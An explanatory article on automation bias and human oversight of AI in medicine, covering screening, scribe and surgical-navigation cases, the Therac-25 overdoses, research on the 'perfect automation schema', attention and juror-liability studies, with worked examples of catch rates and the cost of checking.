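# Belief in infallible machines and human oversight of AI in care

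## AI in care and the people who supervise it

Hospitals, clinics and households increasingly use artificial intelligence to look after people. Programs read scans, suggest diagnoses, write up consultations, show surgeons where their instruments are and monitor the heartbeat of patients at home. The term "AI in care" covers software, and robots that run on it, used in diagnosis, treatment, surgery, nursing, home care and health advice. These systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the output and can overrule it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

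A common worry about human oversight is that people come to believe the machine does not err, and so stop checking it. People disagree about whether this belief is what makes supervision fail, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who supervises what, and how.

This checking is generally called oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. The paper adds that to intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that action is called for and enough control to take it. Some oversight involves reviewing many outputs after the fact, as when a hospital's safety officer watches for a slow decline in a program's accuracy. Most of the argument, though, is about the person who deals with one output for one patient.

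That person's job depends on how the work is divided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and describes three broad arrangements: the AI assists a clinician or acts as a second reader, it decides whose case is looked at first, or it proposes something that a human verifies and signs. Of these studies, 88 were about interpreting diagnostic material and only 11 about paperwork, so the evidence is mostly about people reading scans, slides and traces.

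### Five systems and their supervisors

Germany's breast screening programme is a well-documented case of AI reading medical images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 sites where two radiologists independently read every mammogram and could choose to use a program called Vara MG. Before a radiologist opens a case, the worklist may show a "normal" tag beside it. If the radiologist then judges a scan unsuspicious but the program rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. The supervising radiologist therefore sees the same images as the program and can overrule it. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and rejected the rest. They also sent 8,032 scans tagged "normal" to a conference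 of colleagues, and 20 of those turned out to show cancer.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammography examination a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AJMC (2026). One radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* explains. The AI's output therefore also determined how many radiologists checked it.

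In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and offers possible diagnoses, under very close supervision with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to break in if there was an immediate concern about harm to anyone, if the chat badly upset the patient, if its content could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat met any of these conditions. The supervisor spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to correct the chatbot's statement that a past operation was still to come. As a further check, the clinician who saw the patient up to five days later received a transcript and a summary of the chat. In 16 of the 60 surveys these clinicians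 returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to read this material before the visit.

An AI scribe listens to the consultation and writes a draft note, which the physician reads, edits and approves after the visit. The physician can stop any error they notice, because the draft becomes the record only when they approve it, but they may have only their memory of the conversation to check it against. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in California in which physicians assessed 356 such drafts. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, and in 19 drafts they rated an error as a serious risk if nobody corrected it. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

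Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. That alone does not show carelessness, since two thirds of the assessed drafts had nothing wrong with them. Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole had become *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Omissions are harder to spot, as the review *For the record* points out, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

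Surgeons check while they operate. The TruDi Navigation System, a tool for sinus surgery, helps them track their instruments in real time using imaging data, as MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety* explains. The manufacturer, Acclarent, added a machine-learning algorithm to it in 2021, about three years after launch, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The surgeon holds the instrument and can stop at any instant. But the display by itself gives no sign of whether the position it shows is true. To find out, the surgeon has to compare it with the anatomy, in a camera view or at a landmark whose place is certain, and has seconds in which to do so. (Surgical robots are a separate matter, and differ in how far they act on their own.)

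A home heart monitor gives its supervisor the least information. Typically a patch or small implant records the heartbeat for days or longer, software selects the stretches that look abnormal, and a technician or cardiologist reviews them later. The reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, but may never see a dangerous rhythm that the software missed. The patient is present throughout and can call the clinic, but usually cannot read a trace. Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices* mentions heart monitors that misdiagnosed arrhythmias, or irregular rhythms.

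### Names for the ways supervision goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other information that contradicts it. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is called an error of commission. A doctor makes this error by giving the dose a program recommends when the patient's chart, open on the same screen, records failing kidneys. An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a cardiologist never learns of an abnormal heart rhythm because the home monitor missed it.

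In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured errors of commission in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. They abandoned correct first answers after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%.

A few definitions of automation bias assume an answer to the disputed question of whether a belief in infallible machines causes people's errors. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, describe automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as relying too much on the system, which leaves the question open. They also think a myth of "infallible systems" contributed to the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software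 led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Alberdi (2009) also objected that the word "over-reliance" suggests a misunderstanding of the causes, and so invites remedies, such as more training, that may not address them.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a time. In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the program had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans it had left unclassified. This could be complacency, but it could also be sensible, since the radiologists using the program found cancer in only 20 of 154,891 tagged scans, about one in 7,700 (not counting any cancers everyone missed), and straightforward scans presumably take less time anyway. A clearer case would be a physician who reads every AI-drafted note closely in the first week but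 signs them unread by the third month, even though one note in nine still contains fabricated information.

Trust calibration means trying to match a person's trust in a system to the system's reliability, either overall or case by case. Strong and colleagues use "trust" to mean a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because of what one expects the system to do. Suppose a program that checks head scans for bleeding works well in general but poorly on blurred images. A radiologist with well-calibrated trust relies on the program more for sharp images and reads the blurred ones independently.

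Two rates describe how well a supervisor does. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes. Here are 100 invented head scans, on which the AI is right 90 times:

| | Supervisor accepts the output | Supervisor changes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 87 (right output accepted) | 3 (right output overridden) | 90 |
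| **AI is wrong** | 4 (wrong output accepted) | 6 (wrong output corrected) | 10 |
| **Total** | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The catch rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false override rate is 3 out of 90, or about 3%. Seven patients end up with a wrong result, the 4 missed errors plus the 3 that the supervisor introduced, against 10 if nobody had checked. Had the same supervisor overridden 9 correct outputs, the total would have been 13, and the patients would have done better without the check. In general, if the AI errs at rate *e*, and *c* and *f* are the catch rate and the false override rate, supervision reduces the number of errors only when *c* × *e* is larger than *f* × (1 − *e*). With an AI that is wrong one time in ten, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. With one that is wrong one time in a hundred, it has to be more than 99 times. (This counts every error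 as equally bad, which in medicine it is not.)

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the opposites of these rates: how often people accept correct advice (the hit rate) and how often they accept incorrect advice (the false alarm rate), counting only cases where their own first answer differed from the AI's. It combines the two into a score, *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The score measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, separately from how willing they are to accept advice, so someone who accepts both kinds equally often gets zero. When all 100 cases are counted, the supervisor in the table accepts 97% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.1.

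### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation, where computers were used for monitoring and for recommending actions well before they were in hospitals. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they knew of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also studied airline-type cockpits, found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

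Simulations like these did not compare pilots with and without a computer aid, so they could not show that the aid made pilots miss more. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed this with a simple flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map, which happened 100 times over eight sessions. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

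Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce. Students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was in front of them. Their catch rate was therefore 59% for the aid's silent failures and 35% for its wrong instructions.

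The aid still helped on balance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so the students' supervision added almost nothing.

Only 3 of the 40 students described the aid as fully reliable, and even they estimated elsewhere in the questionnaire that it sometimes failed. On average, the students thought it was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it into error. Within the group, however, those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission). One sentence in Skitka's report states the opposite, but the table of correlations supports this reading. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors, and these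 correlations were stronger (0.44 and 0.66). The students were pressing buttons for course credit, with no patient or passenger at stake, and 39 people is a small sample for correlations of this size.

There are three competing views of what happens when a clinician, patient or caregiver supervises an AI. The first is that people check a machine less carefully when they believe it is error-free. The best-known form of this view is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines perform almost without error, combined with the belief that a machine that errs is useless. The second is that missed errors result from attention, effort and liability, whatever people believe about the machine. The third is that people trust AI too little, and that their review can do harm by replacing right answers with wrong ones.

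## The view that belief in an error-free machine weakens supervision

The simplest explanation for a missed error is that the supervisor did not expect one. People expect machines not to make mistakes, so they check them less and errors go unnoticed.

Each step is plausible, because checking takes time that a busy clinician could spend on something else. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a program is wrong on a share *p* of scans, that a careful second look would catch a share *c* of those errors, and that each catch spares a patient an amount of harm *H*. The radiologist should then expect a second look to prevent *p* × *c* × *H* of harm on average, and should take it whenever that outweighs the good they could do with the time instead. If they put *p* at zero, they will expect a second look to prevent no harm, however serious an error would be and however quick the look. Even a diligent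 radiologist may therefore skip the check if they are wrong about *p*.

The belief can also weaken supervision after a supervisor has checked the patient. When the program's output and the patient's condition disagree, the supervisor has to decide which to doubt. A supervisor who is sure of the program will doubt the patient, the chart or their own observations instead.

If this is how supervision fails, four things should be true, and experimenters can test each of them:

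- People who believe more firmly that a machine does not err miss more of its errors.
- The label "AI" raises acceptance, so people let through more wrong advice when they think a machine gave it than when they think a colleague did.
- One visible failure collapses trust, because a single error is enough to refute a belief in perfection.
- Correcting the belief raises the catch rate.

Firm believers might miss more errors for some other reason, such as inexperience, so the strongest test would be an experiment that corrects the belief and changes nothing else. If people then caught more errors, the belief would have been a cause of the earlier misses. The passage in the EU's AI Act about keeping supervisors aware of automation bias reflects the same hope that correcting people's beliefs will help them catch errors.

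### The Therac-25 overdoses

The best-known medical case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that ran on conventional software, not AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine massively overdosed patients. An operator involved in one of them later testified that she had learned in training of "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible (reproduced in *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation).

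The manufacturer, AECL, told hospital staff much the same. In December 1985 a woman treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on the skin of her hip. The staff considered whether the slotted trays used in her treatment had caused them, and ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy. They also x-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction of the Therac-25 nor an operator error could have caused the damage. AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. Yet it had modified Yakima's machine in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario.

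The staff put the injury down to "cause unknown". Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later said the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had installed extra safety devices and had claimed in writing that these improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

A figure like that changes how likely an overdose seems after a burn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physicist first put the odds of an overdose at 1 to 1,000, and that a striped burn is 10,000 times likelier after an overdose than without one. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an overdose. If overdoses are 100,000 times rarer, the same burn leaves the odds at 10,000 to 1 against.

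The next accident happened in March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and the display showed that it had delivered 6 units of radiation out of 202. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to fetch help when the beam came on again. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

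A physician suspected an electric shock, and the staff went on treating other patients for the rest of the day. An AECL engineer reportedly told them that the machine could not overdose anyone. After tests found nothing wrong, the centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, saw the same message and heard her patient moaning. Both men died of their overdoses.

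This time the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. He and the operator worked out that the fault appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly, as experienced operators naturally did. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type.

Protective hardware circuits work whatever the staff believe. The changes AECL announced in 1987 included a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is unsafe. Leveson and Turner point out that this protects against software errors as well as hardware failures. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software bug, but it also had independent protective circuits, so the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

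The case supports this view better for the people investigating the injuries than for the operators. The Yakima physicist stated the belief that the machine was error-free and said it was why the staff had not suspected an overdose. Hager found the fault after a second injury made the official explanation hard to accept, although that injury also gave him more information.

Operators, however, often saw the machine fail. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator who described her training also said she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She must have known that the machine went wrong, but she believed one particular kind of failure was impossible.

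At Tyler in March, even a suspicious operator would have had little information to act on. The display showed too little radiation rather than too much, the manual did not explain the message, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, quotes Leveson's objection that operators cannot verify a machine without "some means of detecting errors". The history is also incomplete because nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*.

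### The perfect automation schema

In psychology, the idea that people expect perfection from machines began as an explanation for why they used machines too little. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students rated automated aids above human ones, but during the task they were more likely to neglect the automated aid than the human one. The researchers explained this by assuming a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so judge its mistakes more harshly than a person's.

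In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. This is evidence against the idea that telling people about a machine's weaknesses will make them check it more.

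Neither paper's summary mentions a direct measure of the schema, and none existed until Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) presented a questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. One part measures "high expectations" with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The other measures "all-or-none thinking" with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Those who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors. High expectations did not predict the loss, and the two parts were only weakly related.

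The prediction that one visible failure makes trust collapse assumes that the people who expect perfection are also the people who give up on a machine when it fails. In these two studies they were mostly different people, so a collapse of trust is weak evidence that someone had believed the machine was perfect.

Later results are mixed. High expectations were associated with more trust, but all-or-none thinking was not, in two studies with a simulated robot and one in which F-16 pilots judged a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) had 118 people rate a robot's judgements of danger in simulated street scenes. There, all-or-none thinking was associated with lower trust (a correlation of −0.27), while high expectations made no clear difference. The questionnaire may partly explain the mixed results,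 because its items are not very consistent with one another. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote a more consistent version, but it predicted trust only about as well as the old one.

None of those studies measured checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) came closer by asking 475 people online to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor various automated systems, such as a self-driving car or an airliner's autopilot, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). People with higher expectations of automation said they would monitor less (a correlation of −0.25). High expectations were also the only clear predictor when the researchers analysed them together with all-or-none thinking, general trust in machines and two other scales. The paper labels the outcome "complacency", but a higher score means more checking. The result directly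 supports the step from belief to less checking, but the effect is small and concerns only what people say they would do.

The same survey gives some reason to doubt that the belief is common. The average score for high expectations was 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the typical respondent leaned towards disagreeing that machines are always accurate. People may also underrate machines. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that decision makers often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, and suggests the perfect automation schema as a possible reason. Skitka's students also underrated their aid.

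Anyone who uses a single schema to explain both too much and too little reliance has to say when to expect each. The usual answer is that trust starts too high and drops too low after the first mistake. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this pattern and mentions a pilot who thought pilots would probably switch off a ground-collision system after one mistake. If trust does follow this pattern, the danger for patients is greatest before anyone has seen the program fail.

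### The view in medicine today

Medical writers rarely claim that clinicians think AI never errs, though Rosbach and colleagues come close by using the word "infallible" in their definition of automation bias.

In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) argue that how much clinicians trust AI determines whether they reject it altogether, accept its conclusions blindly, or fall somewhere in between. Clinical decisions are often urgent, and the odds of the possible outcomes are often unknown, so people fall back on shortcuts such as deferring to an authority. An AI's estimate can reduce this uncertainty, but it can also fix a physician's mind on one answer, so that they notice mainly what confirms it. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke conclude that giving clinicians AI without measuring or calibrating their trust probably makes decisions more uncertain. They want interfaces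 that prompt reflection, for instance with brief questions or a checklist when a program estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year.

They also acknowledge that physicians often fail to dismiss bad advice from other people. To that extent, a special belief about machines is unnecessary.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, lists medical diagnosis among the areas with evidence of automation bias. According to the report, people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or regard the system as superior to their own judgement. Its suggested remedies include helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. But the belief that a system is superior is much weaker than the belief that it is perfect. A junior doctor who expects to be wrong on two scans in ten, and expects the program to be wrong on one, has a reason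 to follow the program even though they know it errs.

Outside medicine, people state the view more bluntly. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* holds that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they have seen them work or have other data about them, and gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted answers with invented citations. MITRE's *Failure to Launch* attributes high initial trust to a bias towards assuming that automation is perfect. Its main example is a simulated fire emergency in which a robot was supposed to lead 42 people to an exit. The robot got lost and passed obvious exits, but 37 people kept following it. They certainly trusted it too much, but after seeing it get lost, they should no longer have believed it was perfect.

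### Belief in infallibility and justified trust

People can trust a machine a great deal without thinking it infallible. The 475 people in the 2019 survey averaged 3.92 out of 5 for general trust in machines but only 2.65 for high expectations.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives an influential account of what makes trust appropriate. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains two of its terms besides calibration. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's abilities change. A radiologist whose trust has good resolution trusts a program less if its accuracy drops after the hospital buys a new scanner. Specificity is how finely trust varies with the context, as when a radiologist relies on the program less for blurred images. Someone who believes the program is infallible trusts it equally in all these situations.

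In routine work, believing that a machine never errs may make no visible difference. Imagine two radiologists using a program that misses a bleed once in 200 scans. One thinks it never does, and the other knows the true figure. Both might spend ten seconds on a scan that the program calls clear, and both might miss the same faint bleed. They would act differently if the referral mentioned a sudden, violent headache, a classic sign of bleeding, because the radiologist who knows the true figure would have a reason to look again. An experiment that only counts missed errors therefore cannot show which belief a radiologist holds. Measuring trust has a similar problem, since Lee and See found that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

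The staff at Yakima are hard to place on either side of this distinction. They thought an overdose was almost impossible, but the manufacturer, AECL, had given them a written figure for the risk and told them that it knew of no similar injuries.

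## The view that attention, effort and liability explain missed errors

A supervisor can know that a machine makes mistakes and still miss them. They may be busy with something else, think another check is not worth the time, or worry about being held liable if they overrule the machine and are wrong. If these are the main reasons, telling clinicians that AI is fallible will not help much, because their workload and legal risk will stay the same.

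### Attention shared between tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed that attention links the two. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A nurse preparing medicines for six patients while a program monitors their heart rhythms is in that position.

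Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published one of the main experiments behind this account in 1993. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated system for detecting engine faults. For some, the system was equally reliable throughout, and for others it alternated between more and less reliable. When the system missed a fault, people with the steady version noticed about 33% of the time, and people with the changeable version about 82%. In a second experiment, people only had to supervise the system, and those with the steady version no longer had trouble noticing the faults it missed.

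The comparison shows that competing tasks matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out a role for belief in the machine. People still checked in the second experiment, but they had no other task, so even a firm believer might have looked at the gauges because there was nothing to lose by it. A machine that keeps getting worse also gives people evidence that it can fail, which could weaken their belief in it.

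The attention account fits the students in Skitka's study well, because they were busy steering with a joystick while supervising an aid they knew could fail.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. A person can also look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, each unchecked output that turns out fine makes the next check a little less likely. People learn to expect that the output will be fine, so the attention account still involves beliefs. But this expectation may be quite accurate, and it does not require anyone to think the machine is perfect.

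AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that if a diagnostic AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few errors it makes. The agency calls this a vigilance decrement, a term from research on people who watch for rare signals. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, although they had no automated aid to trust.

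### Wrong information from any source

Divided attention explains why nobody checked an output better than it explains why a doctor followed wrong advice after reading it carefully. In a 2026 *NEJM AI* commentary on a trial of doctors working with AI advice, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the second kind of error happens because wrong information misleads clinicians whatever its source, so "automation bias" is an incomplete label.

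Doctors constantly work from information that other people have given them. A referral letter with a diagnosis of migraine can lead a hospital doctor to miss a brain bleed, and so can a program that suggests migraine. To find out how much of the error is due to the machine, an experimenter has to compare the effects of the same wrong advice from a person and from a program.

In a hypothetical experiment, doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly alone, 60% after wrong advice from a program and 62% after the same advice from a colleague. Of the 20 percentage points lost with the program, 18 come from wrong advice in general and only 2 from its coming from a machine. Lessons about the weaknesses of AI would therefore address a tenth of the problem. Without the colleague's figure, researchers would attribute the whole loss to automation bias.

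The argument applies less well to errors of omission. A heart monitor that fails to flag a dangerous rhythm has not given the cardiologist a false statement, though the cardiologist may take the lack of an alert to mean that all is well. And even if programs and colleagues mislead doctors equally, a faulty program can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

### What a check is worth

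Calling people complacent implies that they check less than they should. Moray and Inagaki objected to the word in 2000, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency* that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several displays to watch cannot look at all of them at once. At best, they can look at each one as often as its failure rate and the stakes justify, and they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. A missed error therefore does not prove carelessness unless one can also work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

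The calculation is simple in principle. A check pays when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *K*

where *K* is the cost of checking and the left side is, as before, the probability of an error times the chance of catching it times the harm avoided. Harm and cost need a common unit, so suppose that a hospital would give up 1,000 minutes of a radiologist's time to prevent one missed bleed. A careful second look takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors. (All of these numbers are invented.)

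| AI's error rate | Value of one check | Cost of one check | Checks per error caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 17 | 33 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 167 | 5.6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 minutes | 2 minutes | 1,667 | 56 hours |

The break-even error rate is *K* / (*c* × *H*), or 1 in 300. If the AI errs less often than that, a radiologist who knows its exact error rate should skip the routine second look and spend the time on something else. Their catch rate would fall from 60% to zero. Yet patients would suffer only 1 error per 1,000 scans from the best AI with no checking, compared with 4 per 1,000 from the middling one with every scan checked. A low catch rate can therefore mean either that supervision has failed or that the AI made few errors to catch.

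The answer depends heavily on *H*. Many people would think avoiding a missed brain bleed is worth far more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. At ten times that value, the check is worth making even when the AI errs once in 1,000 scans. *p* also depends on the scan at hand, and may be much higher than average if the image is blurred or the patient has had a sudden, violent headache. The calculation can therefore justify skipping some checks, but not giving every scan the same brief glance.

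The value of a check may fall faster than the error rate, because people find rare things harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. If supervisors behave the same way, a more accurate AI reduces *c* as well as *p*.

In the German breast screening programme, one radiologist working at the median pace of 16 seconds per scan would need about 690 hours to read all the scans tagged "normal", or 34 hours for each of the 20 cancers found among them. Taking 30 seconds per scan, as radiologists did for unclassified ones, would add another 600 hours. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many more cancers the extra time would reveal, which nobody knows.

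*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's actual checking with a calculated optimum in a flight simulation. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that people who had worked with steady, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a more "expensive" way. That counts against the idea that sparse checking is rational. But the best strategy in this model was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. Moray and Inagaki's objection depends on reliability making a difference, so the model is a poor test of it.

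### Blame for disagreeing with the machine

A missed error harms the patient. Checking for errors takes the clinician's time immediately, while missing one affects the clinician later and less directly, partly through the courts. If courts treat doctors who overrule a machine more harshly than doctors who follow it, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow it, whatever they think of the machine.

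Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested potential jurors' reactions to malpractice cases. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group read nothing about AI. Four other groups read that an AI had or had not found the abnormality, and some of these groups also learned the AI's error rate.

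In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In the chest case, which involved a fatal lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

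These jurors punished radiologists for missing what the AI had found, but did little to reward agreement with it. Suppose the AI flags a bleed that the radiologist cannot see. Dismissing the flag risks a lawsuit that the radiologist will probably lose, while accepting a false one means an unnecessary scan for the patient and is unlikely to end in court. The radiologist therefore has a strong incentive to agree. Now suppose the AI calls the scan clear and the radiologist suspects a bleed. Dropping the suspicion offers little legal protection, because half the jurors still found against a radiologist who missed something the AI had also missed, only about six percentage points fewer than when no AI was used. Fear of juries should therefore make radiologists accept false alarms more readily than false reassurance. Bernstein is concerned about false alarms and expects more "defensive medicine",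 in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations.

Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If he is right, belief in an infallible machine can weaken supervision even when the supervisor doesn't hold that belief. A radiologist who knows the program makes mistakes may still defer to it because a jury might not know.

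One result fits this explanation badly. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's "clear" results are wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Jurors who thought the AI was perfect should have treated its agreement with the radiologist as good evidence in the radiologist's favour, so learning about its errors should have made them harsher on the radiologist. Perhaps they concluded that bleeds are hard to see, or that some misses are inevitable.

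Bernstein's team returned to the brain-bleed case in a study published in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the two versions of the case that the researchers randomly assigned to 282 mock jurors. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already present, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for an independent first look. The extra reading takes time, though, which raises *K*.

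The jurors in both studies judged radiologists who had made a mistake. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also asked about doctors who harmed a patient by following an AI's advice. Their participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American malpractice cases usually go to lay juries.

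Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

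Tacconelli and colleagues found that people thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, and saw no meaningful difference when the advice was nonstandard. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a nonstandard dose, so the first comparison mixes two possible reasons for disapproval. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates them:

| | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended it | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended the other |
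|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US adults** | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **German physicians** | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| **German adults** | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

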